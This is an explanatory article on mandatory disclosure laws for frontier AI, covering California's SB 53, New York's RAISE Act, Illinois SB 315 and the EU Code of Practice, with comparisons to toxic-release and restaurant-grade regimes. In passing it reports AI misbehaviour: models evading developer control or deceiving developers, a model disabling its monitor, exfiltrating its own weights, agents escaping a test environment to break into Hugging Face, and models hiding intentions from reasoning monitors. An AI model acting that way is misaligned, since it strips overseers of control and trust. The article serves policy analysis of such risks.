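# Mandatory disclosure laws for frontier AI incidents and training runs

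## What these laws require and whom they bind

Mandatory disclosure laws for frontier AI require the companies building the most capable AI models to report certain facts about those models to a government agency or the public. California enacted the first in the United States in September 2025. New York and Illinois have followed, and the European Union's AI Act covers largely the same companies. The American statutes are procedural disclosure laws, meaning that they specify who must report what, to whom, when and in what form, but contain very little about how safe a model has to be.

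### Frontier models and training runs

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training, in which a program repeatedly feeds the model data, measures how far the output falls from a target, and adjusts the weights to narrow the gap. A training run is a continuous stretch of this computation. Pre-training uses a broad mass of text, code and images. Fine-tuning uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a score for each attempt guides the next adjustment. Each of these changes the weights, so each is a training run, even when a developer performs it on a model it finished long ago.

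"Frontier model" is a policymaker's term. Michelle Lopes Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) explains it as a label for a small group of highly capable general-purpose models that could pose unusually serious risks, and warns that too broad a definition would burden relatively benign models. Legislators have mostly defined frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's threshold is 10^26 operations. A single high-end AI chip, at roughly 10^15 operations a second, would take over 3,000 years to reach that threshold, and 100,000 such chips working perfectly would take about twelve days. Much of the measure's appeal is that very few companies can afford this much computing.

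A company becomes a frontier developer under California's law once it begins training a frontier model, so the law can apply before the company has a finished model or a product.

Hardly anyone outside the company can observe what happens between the start of a training run and the model's release. An outsider may notice a data centre drawing a lot of power. The developer knows what data went in, how much compute the run used, how the model scored on tests of dangerous abilities, and whether it misbehaved. The developer can also use the finished model internally to write code or run experiments without disclosing that it exists.

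The California legislature gave this gap as a reason for acting. It found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes the resulting difficulty as an evidence dilemma, in which regulating early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. According to the report, SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy.

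### Procedure and substance

A substantive rule requires or forbids a particular safety measure, level of risk or release. California nearly adopted several in SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53. The bill would have required developers to build a shutdown capability into their models and imposed know-your-customer rules on cloud computing services, and critics objected that it created new liability for harms caused by AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. The report's motto was "trust but verify," and SB 53 is the legislature's attempt to carry out its recommendations.

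SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill shortly before it passed. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from a biased hiring tool therefore falls outside the definition, whatever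 its scale.

Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its new model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A substantive rule might require the company to withhold the model or add a specified safeguard before release. *Check Before Launch*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, proposes such a rule, under which government vetting would be mandatory and a model that failed could not be released to the public. SB 53 leaves the release decision to the company. It requires a large developer to have already published how it sets its danger thresholds and what it does when a model crosses one, and to publish a summary of the assessment and its results when it releases the model.

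SB 53 also makes developers follow some substantive rules that they write themselves. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation organisation METR, point out that this makes the commitments in the framework legally binding. A developer that had promised never to release a model above its biological threshold would break the law by releasing one, but not if it had promised only to consider the matter. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

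New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also began as a bill built around a substantive rule. Large developers would have had to implement "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster, according to Lawfare, and the state attorney general could have sued those that did not. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after agreeing changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the draft would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and reports that the March 2026 amendments addressed this complaint by aligning the act with California's.

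The EU's Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the AI Act that developers may choose to sign, contains incident reporting much like the American kind. But Kodama and Chen also list requirements in the Code that no American state imposes in this form. Signatories must aim to defend at least against non-state outside attackers and insiders, including a model trying to copy out its own weights. They should also bring in independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

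Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. This seems true of the three state laws, and their supporters would hardly dispute it. John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute. He considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

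### Four kinds of information

Most of these duties depend on the framework, a standing document that describes a developer's general approach to catastrophic risk. Governments want four kinds of information about particular models and events, listed here roughly in the order of a model's life: facts about the training run, assessments of risk from internal use, reports at release, and incident reports.

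A government would get its earliest warning from facts about training runs, such as when a run began and how much compute and what data it used, but California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose almost none of them. Compute determines whether SB 53 applies to a company, yet neither the framework nor the transparency report has to state how much compute a run used, and the company does not have to notify anyone that a run has started. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, according to the legislative digest that CalMatters reproduces, but only when they make a system publicly available to Californians, so it gives no notice of a run in progress.

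Assessments of risk from internal use cover what a model might do inside the company, whether or not the company ever releases it. In California, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it communicates to the office. The developer's framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight mechanisms. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public. The committee's analysis lists their removal from public view among the concessions to opponents, and the summaries are now confidential and exempt from the state's public records act. Because the statute requires summaries of "any" assessment, the office receives summaries of the assessments a developer has made, and how much the developer assesses depends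 on the framework it wrote.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. This is the most familiar kind of report, because the industry already published "system cards" describing new models, and the law accepts a system card that contains the required information. Smaller companies need only give a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. The statute defines deploying as making a model available to a third party, but excludes doing so mainly for development or evaluation. A model that never leaves the company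 therefore never triggers a transparency report, and most disclosure about it comes through the confidential summaries.

Developers cannot schedule incident reports as they can the other disclosures. The three states use the term "critical safety incident", and the EU uses "serious incident". In California, the term covers certain events that caused death or injury and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. A Californian report includes the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event was associated with internal use. Members of the public may also file reports in California.

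### The regimes in force or about to be

California's law was the first of the three state laws to take effect. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). In New York, Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley notes that parts of the act still differ markedly from California's law, despite efforts to align the two (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Governor Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Its state disclosure requirement and whistleblower provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties for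 large developers take effect on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

In Europe, signatories have had to follow the Code of Practice since August 2025. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that the European Commission would enforce it from August 2026.

| Regime | Whom it binds | What they report | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations), with heavier duties for large ones | Framework; transparency report at release; summaries of internal-use risk assessments; critical safety incidents | The public (framework, transparency report); Office of Emergency Services (internal-use summaries, incidents) | 1 January 2026 |
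| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, in the same two tiers | Framework and transparency report on California's model; critical safety incidents | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with framework, internal-use and audit duties for large ones | Framework; transparency report; internal-use risk summaries; critical safety incidents | The public; Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; for incidents, also the Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
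| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 operations and deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver | Safety framework; risk assessments; serious incidents | European AI Office | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

Joseph Dunne of George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center (Dunne 2026) describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set with shared scope and definitions. In his reading, California provides the transparency requirements, New York adds an oversight office to incident reporting, and Illinois adds an independent audit. California's bill also included an audit requirement, starting in 2030, until its sponsors dropped it. The overlap makes compliance easier for companies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that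 California and New York now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. In their January guide, Kodama and Chen told laboratory staff that New York's frameworks would need more detail, but they wrote two months before the amendments, so the guide is out of date on that point.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that no American state law yet covers as wide a range of models, dangers and kinds of damage as the European rules. The European compute threshold is a tenth of California's, the AI Office can designate smaller models individually, and the risks covered include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A company that declines to sign the voluntary Code, as Meta did, is still bound by the Act and must show that it complies by other adequate means. In guidelines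 quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission tells such companies that they may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply.

The United States has no general federal duty to disclose frontier AI incidents or training runs. On 2 December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. A day earlier, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that includes incident reporting, was being reworked. The executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary framework, under which participating companies give the government access to models before deployment.

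## Deciding whether disclosure alone can do the job

A report lowers a risk only if someone behaves differently because of it. A legislature that passes a procedural disclosure law is therefore relying on someone to understand the report and be able to act on it. Governments have also relied on disclosure to reduce risks from restaurants and chemical plants, with mixed results.

### How a report can lower a risk

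Suppose a developer discovers that a model it uses internally can switch off the software that monitors it, and the law requires the developer to report this.

The most obvious way for disclosure to work is through a regulator, who reads and understands a report and then uses a legal power to order a fix, inspect the company or delay a release. California's Office of Emergency Services can read such reports, but SB 53 leaves the decision to use or release the model with the developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if reports sit in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit. They expect the federal government to take the lead on national security, because states often lack the expertise and the political legitimacy. SB 53 mostly depends on a slower process, in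 which legislators learn from the reports and write a better law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Customers and investors may also react to disclosures, but customer pressure works poorly for frontier AI. A diner who sees a bad grade in a restaurant window can eat somewhere else, whereas the harms that SB 53 covers would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly contrasts AI with seat belts and tobacco, noting that individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once the systems are in wide use. Customers also cannot boycott a model that the developer never sells.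 Investors have more reason to read the reports, since a disaster could ruin the company, but they also profit when the company moves fast.

If a model hurts someone, the victim's lawyers can use the developer's earlier reports in court to show what it knew and what it had promised to do. The prospect of such a trial may make the developer more careful. In the tobacco litigation that *The California Report* describes, lawsuits revealed research that the companies had kept secret, and the 1998 settlement required payments of an estimated $200 to $240 billion over 25 years. But the evidence came out decades after the companies had it. The damages from the disasters SB 53 addresses could also exceed what a developer can pay.

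Rival developers may be the best-qualified readers of an incident report. Different models often share a weakness, and *The California Report* cites research in which jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions) made for one language model worked on many others. A developer that learns how a competitor's model disabled its monitor can check its own models for the same fault. It needs technical detail to do this, but SB 53 requires only a short, plain statement, which goes to the state and is exempt from the public records act. A rival will usually learn of the fix only if the first developer volunteers it. When a developer does disclose an incident publicly, skilled readers quickly examine it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena describe how academics,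 sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors then analysed the published facts and identified which questions still needed answers.

Finally, the developer may change its conduct because it has to write things down. Somebody at the company must take charge of the question, collect the test results and get agreement on an answer. The company may then find that nobody had checked, or decide to repair the monitor rather than describe its failure. This is the one route that needs no outside reader at first, though it probably weakens once employees learn that nobody reads what they write. It may well be the most dependable effect of SB 53, and it is certainly the hardest to measure.

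### The evidence from chemical plants and restaurants

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Manufacturing plants must report how much of a listed chemical they released in the previous year if they have more than ten full-time employees and use or produce more than a threshold amount of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures, but the inventory itself does not require any plant to release less.

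Reported toxic releases fell by approximately 40 percent between 1988 and 1999 among chemicals and industries whose reporting rules had stayed the same, according to *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008). EPA (2003) put the decline from 1988 to 2001 at about 54.5 percent.

How much of the reported reduction was real is disputed. GAO's *Toxic Substances*, an audit for Congress, reported that it was difficult to determine whether the early reductions were valid and permanent. Later evidence is mixed. According to Currie and Schmieder, Natan and Miller audited plants that had reported large changes and found that changes in operations and production levels explained over 90 percent of the reductions. Currie and Schmieder also cite Koehler and Spengler, who found systematic underreporting in the aluminum industry. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported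 Data*, Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the plants' reports with readings from EPA pollution monitors and found that the monitors did not always show a matching drop when plants reported large ones. They also found that the plants' figures for lead and nitric acid did not follow a pattern seen in many natural sets of measurements, in which 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. Numbers that people have guessed or invented often break this pattern.

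A plant can also lower its reported releases without becoming cleaner, either by switching to a chemical that is not on the list or by using slightly less than the threshold amount so that it no longer has to report. Bennear (2008) studied the second problem in *What do we really know?*, using data from Massachusetts. Reports can also overstate releases. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, looked into alarming figures for cancer-causing emissions in Portland and found that they were untrue.

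The inventory's figures still seem to reflect real releases. When Currie and Schmieder matched them to birth records, they found that babies did worse in years when their county's reported releases were higher, and that the effect was much larger for chemicals thought to harm development. But none of these studies shows that publication caused the decline. The inventory covered the whole country at once, so there was no comparable group of plants outside it, and the EPA was running a separate program to reduce toxic releases in the same years.

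Los Angeles County allows a better comparison. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens, and two months later the county began giving restaurants letter grades at inspection. By the end of 1998, most cities in the county required restaurants to display their grades. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used inspection records, sales-tax data and hospital admissions to measure the effects. Inspection scores rose by about five percent. Revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the grades were introduced, but afterward an A brought in about five percent more than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent.

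That last figure became famous. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials and commentators cited it in 61 percent of the debates they identified about adopting grades elsewhere. They also found that it did not hold up. The basic comparison behind it is simple, with each term standing for the average of (logged) hospital admissions:

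Effect of grading = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (rest of California after − rest of California before)

The subtraction removes only what affected the whole state equally, so it gives the right answer only if hospital admissions in Los Angeles and the rest of California would have moved in parallel without the grades. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from the original five years to cover 1983 to 2009 and showed that this condition did not hold. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California, and admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and began to fall well before the first grade card. Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their restaurant grading, and it produced almost the same apparent effect there.

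Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply under the same title. They reported that the decline in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and Northern California, but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. A further response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, reports that adding only two earlier years of data removes the evidence of an effect. The critics' case seems stronger, since the counties most exposed to the same outbreak are the natural comparison. But they did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so grades may well have changed how diners and restaurateurs behaved without measurably changing how many people fell ill.

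Scholars have drawn opposite lessons from cases like these. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that mandated disclosure fails because everyone involved has to do too much: the lawmaker must choose the right facts, the company must convey them clearly, and the recipient must read, understand and use them. People meet so many disclosures that they ignore most of them, and lawmakers keep adding more because mandates look cheap and offend few. Ho and colleagues quote their verdict of "spectacular failure". Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil were more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007), arguing that disclosure works when people can fit the information into a decision they already make, and when companies notice the changed decisions and respond. Their model was the restaurant grade, which is simple and visible to diners at the door.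 Ho and colleagues point out that Fung, Graham and Weil relied exclusively on the Los Angeles evidence for that example.

Much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism concerns ordinary people facing mortgage papers and medical consent forms, so it applies less to SB 53, under which a few companies report to officials and specialists. About 23,000 facilities reported to the Toxics Release Inventory in 1999, whereas one competent office could read everything the frontier developers file. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point about lawmakers fits SB 53 better. The bill passed the California Senate 37 to 0, and legislators later narrowed it to meet its opponents' objections.

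### Testing frontier AI against the conditions

The two cases and the two theories suggest five conditions under which disclosure is likely to reduce harm.

| Condition | Restaurant grades | Toxics Release Inventory | Frontier AI under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company produces or checks the facts | Yes: county inspectors | Partly: plants report, and the EPA monitors some chemicals | Weakly: developers test their own models and choose whether to involve outsiders |
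| The reported measure tracks the harm | Disputed | Partly: listed chemicals only | Unknown |
| The facts arrive in time for a decision | Yes: at the door | Late: the EPA published the 2001 figures in June 2003 | At launch for public models; about every three months for internal ones |
| A reader has the power and a reason to act | Yes: diners | Some: neighbors, journalists, regulators | Few |
| The company knows how to improve | Yes | Often | For some dangers |

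The second condition is the most troublesome. Restaurant inspectors know roughly what a dirty kitchen looks like, but *The California Report* finds that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science. Nobody can check the tests against outcomes either, because the catastrophe in question has not happened. Ho and colleagues met a milder version of this problem when planning a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and King County. They found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so erratically that even a 20 percent effect would be hard to detect. A disclosure law for frontier AI could halve the risk of a disaster or have no effect, and comparing outcomes would not show which. Anyone judging SB 53 will have to look at intermediate signs, such as whether a developer changed its safeguards after an assessment or whether an agency acted on a report.

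Timing matters most for models that a company uses only internally. On a quarterly schedule, a developer could use such a model for almost three months before the state received the summary of its risk assessment. Chemical inventories are reported much less often, but a frontier model changes more in a quarter than a chemical plant does in a year.

A restaurant knows how to clean a dirty kitchen, and a developer can add a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. But the developer knows less about how to fix a model that deceives it. *The California Report* cites research from OpenAI suggesting that if a developer monitors a model's written reasoning during training, the model may learn to hide its intentions. In that case, a report could describe the danger accurately, and a company trying to fix it could still make it harder to detect.

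### The case for starting with disclosure

Supporters of SB 53 can accept most of the case against relying on disclosure alone and still want disclosure first, if they think legislators do not yet know enough to write good substantive rules. Governor Newsom took roughly this position when he vetoed SB 1047. In a statement quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

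*The California Report* documents how little AI developers disclosed, using the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. They averaged 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for measures to reduce risk, and 15 percent for their models' effects once in use. Disclosure would help a government buy AI more carefully, design better policy, and direct its limited enforcement staff to the right companies. The cost should be modest, since developers already produce much of the information for their own purposes.

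The report uses the histories of tobacco and oil to argue that a company can hold the best evidence about a danger for decades without the public seeing it. Cigarette companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. The report says it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

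Tobacco is an awkward precedent for relying on disclosure alone. The first federal regulation of cigarettes, in 1966, was a disclosure rule that required one line on the pack saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The industry had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning. *The California Report* calls transparency necessary but insufficient and asks for independent verification as well. A statute that contains only reporting duties therefore enacts only the "trust" half of "trust but verify". The report also anticipates a "race to the top" where outsiders verify disclosures, with companies adopting better safety practices because everyone can see who has not. Without verification, a company could appear safest by writing the best document.

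The report also addresses a related complaint, that openness can be pursued as a substitute for change, which some scholars call "transparency washing." In response, it recommends that disclosures be public wherever possible, so that journalists, researchers and civil society can use them, and that governments have a concrete plan for analyzing what they receive and basing decisions on it. SB 53 follows this advice for frameworks and transparency reports but not for assessments of internal use, which are confidential.

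Ziosi and colleagues, writing a year after SB 53 passed, call the law a critical first step. They argue that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Without these steps, the state will not be able to act on the evidence that SB 53 produces.

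### Reporting tests without having to run them

A law that requires a company to report its test results, but not to run tests, gives the company a reason to avoid testing. For example, a developer might suspect that its new model could help someone plan a cyberattack. If a thorough test confirms this, the developer must publish a summary of the finding and may face pressure to delay the release, whereas without the test it has nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena argue that when only a risk assessment triggers the reporting duty, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, a company has an incentive to skip it or do it less rigorously.

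Less rigorous assessment may be the greater worry, because outsiders can notice a missing test more easily than a weak one. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Dranove and others which concluded that public report cards on heart surgery reduced social welfare because of how hospitals selected patients. Developers can improve their results by choosing easier tests, much as hospitals can improve theirs by avoiding the sickest patients. When Stanford GSB (2005) asked Phillip Leslie, co-author of the restaurant study, about grading health insurers, he worried that they might change their behavior to get the best grade even if the criteria were not ideal.

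SB 53 partly addresses the limits of disclosure by requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. A company that has promised a cyberattack test for every new model breaks the law if it leaves one out. But the company decides what to promise, and its transparency report covers the assessments conducted under the framework, so a company whose framework requires little testing can lawfully publish a report with little in it.

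Developers also have their own reasons to test. They need to know what they are selling, and if they are sued, the plaintiff's lawyer could ask why they never tested. These reasons are weaker for a model that the company uses only internally, because no customer is waiting for the results.

The direct remedy is to require testing. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make every framework cover five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, offensive cyber capability, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy (including loss of control). The developer would have to explain how it evaluates the risk in each area and why its techniques are sufficient, and government examiners could find out if it had skipped an evaluation.

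A legislature can require developers to test whether their models can help with biological weapons, using methods of a stated quality, without deciding how safe a model must be. Each company would remain free to decide what to do about the results. This narrow but substantive rule fixes the main defect in the reporting duty. However, a test that is demanding when the statute is written may be trivial for the next generation of models, so the statute would need to give an agency the power to update the tests. ARI goes considerably further and wants the government to set binding minimum standards for safety measures as well.

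Legislators can also reduce the disadvantages of finding a problem, or make it harder for developers to avoid finding one. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and aggregate some reports, so that no company suffers for having looked for problems. They add that periodic reports, which METR favors, would remove the temptation to rush an assessment just before a launch. *The California Report* recommends legal protection for outside researchers. Many developers' terms of service prohibit safety research on their models, and in March 2024 over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor. A developer gains less by skipping a test if outsiders can run it, but outsiders cannot test internal models because they have no access to them.

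### Weakening a published promise

A developer may also lawfully change what it has promised. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, to publish the new version and a justification. The statute gives no official the power to reject the new version or the justification. The framework must still address every topic on the statutory list, such as outside assessment and the security of model weights, but the developer can weaken its commitment on a topic.

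Anthropic, which had supported the bill, dropped a safety pledge within two months of the law taking effect. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy is organized around safety roadmaps and risk reports, so Anthropic may disclose more while making weaker commitments.

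SB 53 covers such a change only if the policy is part of the framework that the developer publishes under the statute. If a company keeps a separate document for legal compliance, the rule on changes does not apply to its voluntary policy. If the pledge to pause was part of the statutory framework, continuing development without adequate safeguards would have broken the law before the change but would be lawful afterward. The company would have to publish the new text and a justification, and "our competitors are not pausing" would be enough if it was honest.

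The duty to comply still has some value here. A developer that no longer wants to keep a published promise has to weaken it openly and give reasons, which critics, employees and legislators can then attack. It cannot leave the promise on its website and quietly ignore it, and the ban on misleading statements also covers what a large developer says about following its framework. Anthropic's rewrite attracted press coverage within days. The law matters more for a less forthcoming company, which might otherwise have said nothing.

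The 30 days allow a developer to change its framework, release a model under the new terms, and tell the public only afterwards. A drafter could easily fix this, without dictating any safety measure, by adding a rule that no material change takes effect until the developer has published it. The required contents of the framework offer another way to constrain changes. SB 53 already makes the developer describe how it revisits and updates the document, and a developer that commits itself there to board approval or a waiting period has to comply with that too.

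Making developers' promises legally binding may make those promises vaguer. The more precisely a developer commits itself, the more ways it has to break the law, so its lawyers may advise it to replace "we will not release" with "we will consider". The resulting document would be easier to enforce but would commit the developer to less.

ARI would deal with both problems by having a regulator, not the developer, set minimum standards for every framework and revise them on a fixed cycle. Technical requirements could relax as safety science improved, but the public's margin of safety could never fall below that of the previous cycle. This addresses the reason for Anthropic's change better than any disclosure rule can. A pledge to pause puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals have made no such pledge, and publishing the pledge does not reduce that disadvantage. A common minimum would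 bind the rivals as well.

Under the blueprint, a developer that demonstrates a stronger safety measure can also prompt the regulator to require more in the next cycle. A company might hide its best measures to avoid a stricter rule, much as a company under SB 53 might avoid a revealing test. Government examiners inside the company would make hiding them harder, but they are a much larger undertaking than a filing requirement.

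## Choosing between one-off and continuing disclosure

A disclosure law has to specify when a developer reports as well as what it reports. Transaction-based disclosure requires a report at a single event, such as the release of a model. Under continuing disclosure, the developer reports at fixed intervals and whenever something material changes. SB 53 contains some of both, with transparency reports at release and quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments. However, a legislator who borrows a familiar American procedure may well find that it was designed for a single event.

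### Four procedures built around one event

The Securities Act of 1933 governs the sale of new shares to the public. To sell them, a company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. First-time sellers usually use Form S-1. Jia explains in *The LLM Public Offering* that the company must include everything the form lists, plus any material information needed to keep its statements from being misleading. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important when deciding whether to buy. SEC staff comment on the statement, and the company amends it in response. The staff check the disclosure but do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The company cannot complete any sale until the statement takes effect. Investors can later sue over a material falsehood, but the court considers whether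 the statement was accurate when it took effect, so later changes in the facts do not make it false.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before they close a merger or acquisition above a certain size. They must then typically wait 30 days, according to *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification*, a submission from the technology policy think tank ITIF. If the deal worries the agencies, they can issue a Second Request, which demands many more documents and prolongs the wait, and they can go to court to block the merger. The filing lets the agencies see the deal while they can still stop it, because merged companies are hard to separate, but it does not settle whether the merger is lawful. Companies that have not closed within a year of the end of the waiting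 period must file again.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments, and publishes a final version before it decides. Opponents can sue, and a court can send the agency back to do the study properly, but it cannot use NEPA to make the agency choose the greener option. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Forest Service had decided to permit a ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer. The Supreme Court held that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Once it had studied the effects, the Forest Service could have allowed the resort under NEPA even if it would wipe out the whole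 herd.

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wants to make or import a chemical that is not on the EPA's inventory of existing chemicals must file a premanufacture notice at least 90 days beforehand. The notice gives the chemical's identity, its expected volume and uses, the likely exposure of workers, and any test data the company already has. The company does not generally have to run new tests, so the notice can omit hazards the company has not looked for. Since 2016 the EPA has had to reach a finding on every notice, and it can restrict the chemical, prohibit it or order tests. When production begins, the company tells the EPA, which adds the chemical to the inventory. Other companies can then generally make it without filing a notice.

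Each of these procedures is designed for cases where something will happen on a particular date, the thing under review is complete enough to describe, and someone still has a decision to make.

| Procedure | Dated event | Finished object | Decision still to be taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share registration | Sale of the shares | An offering on stated terms | Investors decide whether to buy |
| Premerger notification | Closing of the deal | The deal the companies have agreed | Agencies decide whether to sue |
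| Environmental impact statement | The agency's approval | A proposed project | The agency decides whether and how to proceed |
| Premanufacture notice | First manufacture or import | A chemical with a fixed structure | The EPA decides whether to restrict it |

They also all impose a pause, so nobody may sell the shares, close the merger, approve the dam or make the chemical until the procedure is complete. SB 53 has a similar trigger but no pause, because a developer may publish its transparency report when it releases the model. A user, unlike an investor, may therefore get the report only once the model is already on sale.

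### Changes after the filing

A one-off filing can become outdated if its subject changes. The Supreme Court has twice considered when agencies must update their environmental impact statements under NEPA. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Army Corps of Engineers was building a dam in Oregon when new information emerged about its effects. The Court held that an agency must supplement its statement if major federal action remains to be taken and the new information shows a significant effect that the agency has not already considered. It added that agencies need not do so every time new information emerges, and it accepted the Corps' judgment that this information was not significant enough.

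*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) concerned federal land in Utah where off-road vehicle use had grown. Environmental groups wanted the Bureau of Land Management to supplement the impact statement for its land-use plan. The Supreme Court refused to require this because the relevant action was the approval of the plan, which the Bureau had already completed. No action remained for a supplement to inform, however much damage the vehicles were now doing.

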